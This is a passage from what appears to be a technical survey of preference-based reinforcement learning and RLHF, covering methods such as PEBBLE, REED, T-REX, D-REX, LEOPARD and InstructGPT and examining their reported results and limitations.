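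Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a synthetic labeller on three locomotion tasks: a walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched its underlying off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. A person making 750 comparisons an hour would need just under two hours to provide that many. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward baseline even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

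Manipulation tasks took far more comparisons. On six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does things like open doors and press buttons, PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward, but it used between 2,500 and 50,000 comparisons, depending on the task. Labelling 50,000 comparisons would take 67 hours.

PEBBLE's best-known result is a Hopper backflip learned from 50 human comparisons, whereas a 2017 paper used 900. The 18-fold reduction is impressive, but it did not come from a controlled experiment. In both cases the researchers made the comparisons themselves, and neither paper measured the quality of the flips on a common scale.

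### Learning from the clips that nobody judged

PEBBLE's reward model learns only from judged clips, which are a small part of the agent's experience. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, put the rest to use with a method called REED:

1. A network turns each state and action into a compact representation, and trains by predicting the representation of the next state. It uses every step the agent has taken, and needs no human answers.
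2. A single linear layer turns this representation into a reward, and the comparisons train the model to predict which clip wins.
3. The agent trains on the reward, gathers new experience, and the process repeats.

If two actions lead to similar outcomes, their representations should be similar, so an answer about one also gives information about the other. The theory's known features share information between actions in the same way, but here the network has to learn the features. In a 500,000-step run, 50 comparisons between pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps. The remaining steps, at least 99% of the run, can still improve the representation.

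Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with PEBBLE and three other PEBBLE extensions. The table shows normalised returns with an error-free synthetic labeller. The returns are averaged over ten runs and over the whole of training, so they reflect how fast each method learned as well as its final result. REED has two figures, one for each version of its prediction task.

| Task | Steps | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons | PEBBLE, 50 | REED, 50 | Best other method, 50 |
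|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500,000 | 74% | 21% | 66% and 62% | 47% |
| Cheetah | 500,000 | 86% | 35% | 63% and 70% | 55% |
| Quadruped | 1 million | 56% | 38% | 65% and 31% | 83% |

Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED with 50 comparisons performs as well as existing methods with 500. In their results, one version of REED does so on the quadruped, but both versions fall somewhat short on the walker and the cheetah. They also state in the abstract that REED reached 83% of true-reward performance on one of the tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identifies that task as the quadruped, but in the 2024 results a competing method, Meta-Reward-Net, reached 83% and REED reached at most 65%. It is safer to conclude that the better version of REED recovered roughly two thirds of true-reward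 performance on these tasks with 50 comparisons, which is still a large improvement on PEBBLE.

REED's gains were smaller on manipulation tasks. When a simulated arm had to press a button, REED reached 49% with 2,500 comparisons and PEBBLE 37%, but with 10,000 they were level. One version of REED failed completely on the manipulation tasks because it learned to give every state the same representation. Successive states in these tasks look much alike, which makes this failure more likely when a network is trained only to predict the next representation.

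### Planning in a learned model

A learned model of the environment can also replace some interactions with it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) first trained a network to predict how each action changes the state. A planner then used the network to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, scored them with the learned reward, and refined the best ones over several rounds. The labeller compared predicted trajectories from different rounds, so the robot never had to carry out the bad ones. This labeller was a program that made no mistakes and skipped close comparisons.

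In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, their method, MoP-RL, reached the goal every time after 30 training attempts, while PEBBLE took 200. In a simulated task where a robot arm scratches an itch, both methods had 80 comparisons, and MoP-RL performed better after 8 attempts than PEBBLE did after 100. But these counts leave out the attempts used to train the dynamics model:

| Task | Attempts before comparisons (MoP-RL / PEBBLE) | Attempts during reward learning | Total |
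|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 / 150 | 30 / 200 | 1,030 / 350 |
| Itch scratching | 2,500 / 150 | 8 / 100 | 2,508 / 250 |
| Maze from images | 2,000 / 5,000 | 800 / 3,300 | 2,800 / 8,300 |

MoP-RL used about three times as many attempts as PEBBLE in the simple maze and ten times as many for itch scratching. It used fewer in the maze seen through images, where, with 1,000 comparisons each, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time and PEBBLE never did. MoP-RL compares better when one robot serves many people, because it can reuse its dynamics model, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If PEBBLE could also reuse its early exploration, the two methods would break even on attempts at five users in the simple maze.

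Liu and colleagues also pre-trained the reward on imperfect demonstrations. They cloned a policy from the demonstrations, ran it inside the learned model with varying amounts of random action, and assumed that noisier runs were worse. This assumption is reasonable when the cloned policy is at least fairly good, because random actions then usually make it worse. The method produced ranked trajectories without asking a human or moving the robot. In the simple maze, two demonstrations raised success after 18 attempts from 0% to 100%. In the image version, ten demonstrations raised it from 25% to 69%.

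Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, avoid the large initial dataset by learning the dynamics, the reward and the value of future states at the same time. Several copies of each model make separate predictions, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The planner looks $K$ steps ahead for the trajectory with the highest

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu_r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d\big)+\gamma^K\big(\mu_q+\lambda_q\sigma_q\big)$$

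where $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward, $\mu_q$ is the predicted value of everything after the last planned step, and $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_q$ are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value. The $\lambda$ weights make uncertain trajectories more attractive, as in the optimistic algorithms from the theory. Once the comparisons run out, an ordinary learned policy takes over from the planner.

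On ten Meta-World tasks with a synthetic labeller and one million steps each, UBP2 averaged a 76% success rate over training. Three other methods scored between 61% and 63%, including a version of UBP2 without the uncertainty terms. The advantage varied by task. UBP2 averaged 78% at opening a drawer, against 44% for the next best method, but only 30% at using a hammer. Leaving out uncertainty about dynamics lowered the overall average to 70%, while leaving out uncertainty about reward barely changed it, at 75.5%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how the environment works, which takes interactions but no human answers.

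### Getting down to ten comparisons

The systems that need the fewest comparisons already have another source of information. *OPRIDE* (2026) starts with a recorded dataset without rewards. It picks informative pairs of trajectories for comparison, fits a reward to the answers, and uses that reward to label the whole dataset for training. It reports strong results on Meta-World tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

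Ten choices between two trajectories carry at most ten bits, so nearly all the information the final policy uses to move the arm must come from the recordings. The recordings also help explain why offline comparisons worked in *OPRIDE* but failed in Pong. Christiano and colleagues collected their offline comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played badly, whereas a recorded dataset can already include the behaviour that the reward function has to score.

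Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a pretrained vision-language model to answer most comparisons. Their system sends the uncertain ones to a more reliable labeller and uses that labeller's answers to improve the model. On several robot manipulation tasks, the system matched or beat earlier preference-based methods with up to 80% fewer queries to the reliable labeller. When they reused the improved model on other tasks, the cumulative reduction reached 90%. The total number of comparisons does not necessarily fall, because the model still answers the easy ones.

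### Choosing which pairs to compare

To save comparisons, Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some of their tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. In PEBBLE's experiments, choosing uncertain pairs helped on the quadruped and most of the harder manipulation tasks, but made little difference on the walker and the cheetah.

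Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit on the quadruped in *B-Pref*. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour was no better than choosing at random. Methods that chose pairs the reward model was unsure about received more "equally good" answers but still trained better agents, so a tie on such a pair can be informative. Asking more of the questions early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

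The choice of which pairs to compare can matter a lot in a particular system. In UBP2, Nabail and colleagues favoured pairs that combined high predicted reward with uncertainty about the reward. Turning this off lowered the average success rate from 76% to 69%. When they instead chose the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict, the average success rate at opening a door was 0.1%. A selection rule that worked well for one algorithm can therefore fail badly with another.

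### What mistakes cost

These counts are all lower than they would be with people, because the simulated labeller makes no errors. *B-Pref* therefore defines five labellers that each differ from the error-free one in one way. One chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, and another reverses 10% of its answers. A third skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour, a fourth calls close pairs equal, and a fifth gives more weight to the end of a clip.

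Wrong answers harmed training the most. Letting the labeller skip a pair or declare a tie sometimes produced better results than the error-free labeller did, especially on the quadruped. This is likely because the error-free labeller always picks a winner, even when one clip is only slightly better, and that choice counts as much as any other in training the reward model.

Metcalf and colleagues measured these effects for PEBBLE at several budgets. Their results for the quadruped, again as normalised returns, show how much mistakes can cost:

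| Synthetic labeller | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 56% | 86% | 94% |
| Calls close pairs equal | 66% | 88% | 110% |
| Gives more weight to the end of a clip | 47% | 73% | 93% |
| Chooses at random, favouring the better clip | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| Reverses 10% of answers | 48% | 53% | 55% |

With 10% of answers reversed, 2,000 comparisons gave results no better than 500 without errors. Adding comparisons barely helped, whereas the labeller that overweighted the end of each clip had almost matched the error-free labeller by 2,000. The standard deviation across runs was 13 to 26 percentage points, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the harm from wrong answers at the larger numbers of comparisons is too large to be noise.

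Lee and colleagues tried to limit the damage from wrong answers with label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be less certain of every answer, but found that it didn't help. REED limited the damage by using unjudged experience. With 10% of answers reversed, its better version reached 64% on the quadruped from 500 comparisons, more than PEBBLE reached with 2,000.

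## Simulator experiments against the demonstrators

To find out whether an agent can outperform its teachers, researchers need demonstrations with known scores as well as normalised returns. Ibarz and colleagues had recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games, with three to nine episodes of each.

### Nine Atari games and one expert

Six of the games also appeared in the 2017 experiments. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring by itself rarely scores in them.

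The agent first cloned the demonstrations and played with the cloned policy. A labeller compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from that play, and a reward model learned from the answers. The agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds, with new comparisons between rounds. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Most runs used a synthetic labeller, but contractors answered in some. There were four set-ups:

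- imitation of the demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning
- comparisons without demonstrations
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels, where a program paired early clips of the agent with random clips of the expert and recorded the expert's as better

The automatic labels added up to 1,000 comparisons at no human cost.

The agent used DQN, so the results don't depend on policy gradients. The demonstrations stayed in its replay buffer permanently. An extra loss term pushed the value of the expert's action above those of other actions by a fixed margin, so the agent kept imitating throughout training.

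Demonstrations plus comparisons beat imitation in every game except Private Eye. The paper also gives two stricter counts. The combination beat imitation in seven games with only about 1,000 comparisons, and every condition beat imitation in six. Both counts can be correct if, in one game, the combination was ahead at the smallest budget in some set-ups but not others.

Beating the expert was much rarer. The table compares the expert with agents that had the full schedule and automatic labels, and with the same algorithm trained on the true game score.

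| Game | Expert's average | Expert's best | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
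| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only in Pong and Enduro. The Breakout agent also scored slightly higher than the expert's best game, but its scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether it learned to send the ball behind the wall of bricks. The expert was weak in all three games and lost at Pong on average, which is consistent with the theorem about beating a demonstrator.

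Even with the true reward, the agent beat the expert's best score in only four of the nine games, so a perfect reward model probably would not have been enough in the other five. In Seaquest, however, the learned reward was clearly part of the problem. The agent never learned to surface its submarine, because it could earn more by staying down and shooting until it ran out of oxygen. The comparisons also didn't capture how much more a rescue was worth than a kill, because a labeller who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10.

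### When demonstrations help and when they get in the way

In Hero, extra comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Rewards are sparse in these two games, so most pairs of short clips contain no points, and the synthetic labeller labels them equal. The agent can't learn where to go from more labels of this kind. A demonstration leads it to places where points are available, and the labeller can then rank clips from those places.

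The contractors tried to reward promising exploration before any points appeared, but this often produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour that the reward model had learned to score highly. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked down clips in which the character died, a penalty the game itself doesn't have, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. Human answers worked better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider.

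In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone, probably because the clone was already good and the reward model learned very little from the sparse comparisons, so maximising its reward led the agent away from the expert's route. Automatic labels largely prevented the damage by training the reward model to rate the expert's behaviour highly. The same labels hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert never sent the ball behind the wall.

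In Enduro, by contrast, demonstrations lowered the agent's score from 1,600 to 1,200 when it had 6,800 comparisons. Exploration no longer limited the agent, and the imitation loss kept training it to copy a demonstrator it already outperformed. Phasing out that loss during training improved the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Macuglia and colleagues' BRIDGE has a similar weakness in theory when the demonstrator is consistently mediocre.

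### What the demonstrations saved

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The saving was larger in Q\*bert, where 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations beat 6,800 without them. At 750 comparisons an hour and 15 recorded steps a second, that is about 2.9 hours of human time instead of 9.1. Recording the demonstrations took nearly half of the 2.9 hours, and the agent may not have needed them all. Across the games, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, gave a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set.

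These savings came mainly from the three exploration games and Q\*bert. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, so the time spent recording them would have been better used for comparisons or saved.

### The frozen-reward test

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although these agents had a good reward model from the first step, none did significantly better than the agents trained with online comparisons, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed, because they had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

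With online comparisons, a labeller sees such behaviour once it becomes common and can rate it lower. Scores still dropped temporarily in some online runs, especially when labels were noisy, but only the frozen rewards led to persistent exploitation. This limits the reuse of learned rewards, because a reward that trained one agent well can fail with another that explores differently.

### Learning from ranked failures

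Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used a frozen reward from the start and much worse demonstrations. Their algorithm, T-REX, works as follows:

1. Record several attempts of varying quality and rank them from worst to best.
2. Cut out many pairs of snippets from differently ranked attempts, and label each snippet from the better attempt as preferred.
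3. Fit a reward to these labels with the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Train a new agent on the reward, with no further human input.

A partly trained agent provided 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games. These formed 66 pairs per game, from which the program produced 6,000 pairs of snippets for most games. Some of the labels were wrong, since a poor game can contain a good moment. The program therefore never compared a snippet from the worse game with an earlier one from the better game, which made the reward more likely to increase as the game progressed.

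The table gives the scores of T-REX and of a cloning method that, like T-REX, saw only the screen and had to infer the demonstrator's actions:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
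| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and at least doubled its score in four of them. These margins somewhat overstate T-REX's advantage, because each figure comes from the best of three training runs. The demonstrations were also weak. Those used by Ibarz and colleagues were 38 times better on average, and in Seaquest, the T-REX score that beat the best demonstration is about 1% of their expert's average.

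T-REX scored higher than Ibarz and colleagues' agents in three of the seven games they shared (Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest) and lower in the other four. It used about 1% as many comparisons, but each one covered two whole games instead of two 1.7-second clips, so human time fell by a smaller proportion.

An agent can beat the demonstrator even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, predicted and true scores matched poorly, but the agent found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

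The simulated robots show extrapolation more clearly. T-REX learned to travel a distance of 46.9 from nine recordings of a clumsy HalfCheetah, the best of which covered 12.5. The new policy crawled much like the demonstrations, but faster. With 24 better recordings, the best of which covered 89.9, T-REX reached 143.4, compared with 199.1 for training on the true reward. But on the four-legged Ant, T-REX reached only 7.3 from 40 recordings, the best of which covered 54.6. The learned reward tracked the true one less closely there.

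These rankings came from the true scores. Brown and colleagues also had six online workers compare each pair of Atari demonstrations and took the majority answer. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed completely in Enduro, where the answers were least accurate. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues used recordings of human novices, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero.

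Ranking may not require a person. When the researchers ordered the robot recordings by when the learning agent produced them, results were comparable in most cases, because later attempts were generally better.

### Making the ranking with noise

D-REX, the follow-up by Brown and colleagues, runs a cloned policy and ranks the runs by the share of random actions in each, as Liu and colleagues' later method also does. It then fits a T-REX reward to that ranking, so it needs neither a ready-made ranking nor a recording of someone improving.

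On Atari, the program ran the clone 20 times at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions. This turned ten unranked demonstrations into 100 ranked runs. For each of the two simulated robots, a single 1,000-step demonstration was enough. The demonstrations again came from partly trained agents, and the scores from the best of three runs. The last column shows an agent that learned from no demonstrations and received one point for every step:

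| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 624 |

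D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks without any human comparisons. Behavioural cloning beat the best demonstration only in Q\*bert, and only slightly. Much of D-REX's own Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Hopper, an imitation method called GAIL scored 2,700, higher than D-REX. GAIL uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator. Its Hopper score shows that even a method that aims at imitation can sometimes outperform the demonstrator.

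Some agents sat at the start screen, collecting a small learned reward for staying alive. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues had to add recordings of a player doing nothing and rank them last.

The ranking depends on noise making the clone worse. This held on average in all nine tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that it may not hold in more complex ones. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training on a fixed reward, which can mislead an agent in states the demonstrations never reached. The results above only partly support this criticism. Agents trained on fixed rewards beat weak demonstrators in most of these games, but T-REX scored zero in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, two of the games where Ibarz and colleagues' frozen rewards also failed.

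### Fitting one reward to both kinds of data

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations mainly to train the policy and comparisons mainly to train the reward. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead fit one reward to everything throughout training. (This is a different Brown from the one behind T-REX.) Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far. For a trajectory $\tau_i$ that beats a set of others, the model gives

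$$P=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+\sum_{\tau_k\prec\tau_i}e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

where $R$ is the learned total reward and $\beta$ measures how reliable the feedback is. With one worse trajectory, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With nine that all score 3 points lower and $\beta=1$, the probability is 69%, so fitting the data pushes the demonstration further ahead. As the agent improves, its new attempts join the losing side. The method can also use rankings among demonstrations and examples of bad behaviour.

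The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, using synthetic feedback and 16 runs per setting. It beat the usual method, which learns a reward from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. On HalfCheetah, for example, LEOPARD scored 5,650 from 4 demonstrations and 256 comparisons, while the best version of the usual method scored 1,540. LEOPARD also beat AILP, an earlier method that trains one reward on both kinds of data. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that AILP's two training objectives may conflict.

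The next table shows LEOPARD's results with each kind of feedback. The runs that combined demonstrations and comparisons used half as many of each as the runs that used only one.

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 to 1,024 comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| 4 to 8 good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

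The combination was never the worst of the three, but demonstrations alone had the highest average on two tasks. Most of the differences between the last two rows are within the noise. The failure on Cliff Walking is clearer. The agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal, and episodes last 250 steps, so a score of −252 suggests that the agent learned to avoid the cliff but never reached the goal. This resembles the failures in Montezuma's Revenge, even though the synthetic labeller gave credit for getting closer to the goal.

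*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments and also found no single best kind. Demonstrations worked best on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, but scores for groups of similar states and actions generally worked best elsewhere.

Other recent work changes what people compare. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a robot starts with a few demonstrations, and a person can override its actions during training. Each override counts as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot proposed, so it supplies both a demonstration and a comparison. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare behaviour on several separate qualities, such as speed, instead of giving one overall verdict. The demonstrations included fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on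 a right peg. The resulting policy placed objects on the right peg faster than any demonstration had, while a policy trained on overall verdicts did not improve on the demonstrations. Extrapolating from the left peg to the right is a modest step, but it came from human judgements.

### What a known score leaves untested

The agent that received one point per step beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert without any information about the task from people. In these games, agents that survive longer also tend to score more. Similarly, *BEDD* (2023) notes that agents rewarded only for novelty do well in some Atari games because anything other than the intended play soon sends them back to the start. A high score in such a game is weak evidence that the agent learned the task from human data. D-REX beat its demonstrations in Enduro and Seaquest, which are better tests because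 an agent can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing.

These experiments also use the true score in ways that would be impossible on a new task. Brown and colleagues used it to rank most of the T-REX demonstrations and to pick the best of three training runs. The demonstrators in the T-REX, D-REX and LEOPARD experiments were mostly programs trained on the same score, and their mistakes may be easier to rank than a person's. Replacing the synthetic labeller with people sometimes lowers performance only slightly. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets fell from 78.6 to 75.5, though the score on one walking dataset fell from 108 to 91.

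The MineRL BASALT competitions had no known score. The organisers chose Minecraft tasks that are hard to describe with a reward function, and *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) made the efficient use of human feedback an explicit goal. Entrants could use demonstrations, comparisons or other kinds of feedback. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 edition, in which people judged the finished agents and the organisers turned their judgements into ratings. An agent can't do well under this kind of judging just by surviving, but every evaluation takes human time, so it is hard to repeat a run 16 times or try many settings.

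## Language-model experiments on copying and on preferences

As with the BASALT tasks, nobody has a formula for the quality of summaries or answers to everyday questions. Researchers who train language models on these tasks instead ask people, or another language model, which of two responses is better.

The reward used in training can come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons, as in the 2017 loop, or from an existing language model prompted to judge each response, which requires no new human comparisons. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, a program can supply the reward. Reward models and model judges make mistakes that training can exploit, while a correct program makes none about the property it checks. Results with program-checked rewards are therefore only indirect evidence about learning from preferences.

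### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Many Reddit users end a long post with their own short summary, and the researchers used these summaries as demonstrations. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and set aside about 5% of them for validation.

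"Learning to summarize from human feedback" first trained a model to imitate human-written summaries. It then fitted a reward model to 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which paid labellers made in large batches between training runs. Finally, it used a policy-gradient method to maximise this reward, with the usual KL penalty.

Labellers compared the models' summaries with ones the original posters had written. The labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, but its summaries were longer, which explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

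The model trained on preferences therefore beat the original posters, who had supplied the demonstrations, while the clone lost to them more often than it won. The clone lost even though every model in the final evaluation used a temperature of zero, and low temperature had helped the chess models outperform the players they learned from.

However, these demonstrators were fairly easy to beat. Labellers gave the posters' summaries the top mark for overall quality 23% of the time, compared with 20% for the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 45% for the preference-trained one. Paid writers with clear instructions would probably have set a higher standard.

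The experiment also doesn't show which kind of data is more efficient, because the preference-trained models used all the demonstrations as well as the comparisons. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations to clone. If the timings that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated for book passages applied here, 64,832 comparisons would take about 1,900 hours, in which labellers could write roughly 18,000 summaries. Reinforcement learning also required about 320 GPU-days of computing for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

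Each doubling of the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 raised it by only around 3%. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by 1.8% without any extra human work.

The preference-trained models also performed well on a new kind of text. When Stiennon and colleagues gave them news articles, the larger model did almost as well as one of the same size trained on summaries of news articles, even though it had seen no news during fine-tuning. In this case, preference training on one task removed the need for most of the demonstrations on another.

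### Following instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same recipe to a much wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI customers. About 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to copy those answers. For each of the 33,000 prompts in another dataset, the contractors ranked four to nine model responses. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels then produced InstructGPT.

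A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the dataset contained between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Many of them are redundant, as in Wu, Ouyang and colleagues' sets of three summaries. A full ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half the maximum for 36 independent choices. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They avoided this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking together. A published count of comparisons can therefore overstate how much human judgement the dataset contains.

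Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73% of the time. They also preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. These results only compare models, so they don't show whether InstructGPT wrote better answers than the contractors did.

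As with the Reddit summaries, InstructGPT had more human data than the supervised model. But adding demonstrations of the wrong kind wouldn't have closed the gap. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained to copy 13,000 answers to realistic requests. Unlike those 13,000 demonstrations, the public examples mostly didn't cover the right behaviour, because public collections favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while over half of the customers' prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

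The supervised models also showed that log-loss can worsen while output quality improves. Their loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is usually a sign to stop. But further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the researchers trained for 16 passes. They then used the reward model to choose the final supervised model, so even the baseline benefited a little from the rankings.

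### Why a learned reward should add nothing

A cleaner experiment gives both methods the same human data. DPO makes this possible because it trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training with a reward model usually works better than DPO, although in theory the separate model shouldn't help. It is computed from the same comparisons, so it can't add information about human preferences, and sampling new responses from the policy doesn't add human judgements either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues investigated this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

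They first proved that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. The proof relies on the fact that any policy $\pi$ also defines a reward, namely the log-probability it gives to a response:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

This analysis assumes that the reward model can represent these rewards and no others, and that every optimisation succeeds perfectly. It leaves out the reference policy for now, so reinforcement learning maximises the reward plus a bonus for varied responses (the policy's entropy).

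1. Fit a reward to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. Every candidate is the log-probability of some policy, so the best fit is $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that fits the comparisons best.
2. Maximise this reward plus the entropy bonus. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$.
3. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$, reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct fitting would have found.

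For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 75% of the time. The fitted reward for A is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, higher than for B. Reinforcement learning then makes A three times as likely as B, so the policy gives A 75% of the time. Fitting the policy directly to the preferences produces the same odds. A second theorem shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty relative to a reference policy gives the same result as DPO.

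Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are. If a separate reward model helps in practice, one of the ideal conditions must fail.

### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues tested this on the Reddit task, using models from the Pythia family with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each experiment began with a clone of the posters' summaries. In the offline version, DPO trained the clone on the human comparisons, of which there were about 93,000 in the released data. The online version had extra steps:

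1. Fit a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same clone.
2. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
3. Rank them with the reward model, and make a new pair from the best and the worst.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings as before.

Both versions used DPO, so the results do not depend on any advantage of policy gradients. "Online" here means that the responses were newly generated. The reward model chose between them, without new human answers.

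GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the resulting summaries on 600 held-out posts. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. Chance alone would typically move a win rate on 600 posts by about two points. Sampling 25 summaries for each of 93,000 prompts produces about 2.3 million summaries, so the improvement required computation and interactions but no human time.

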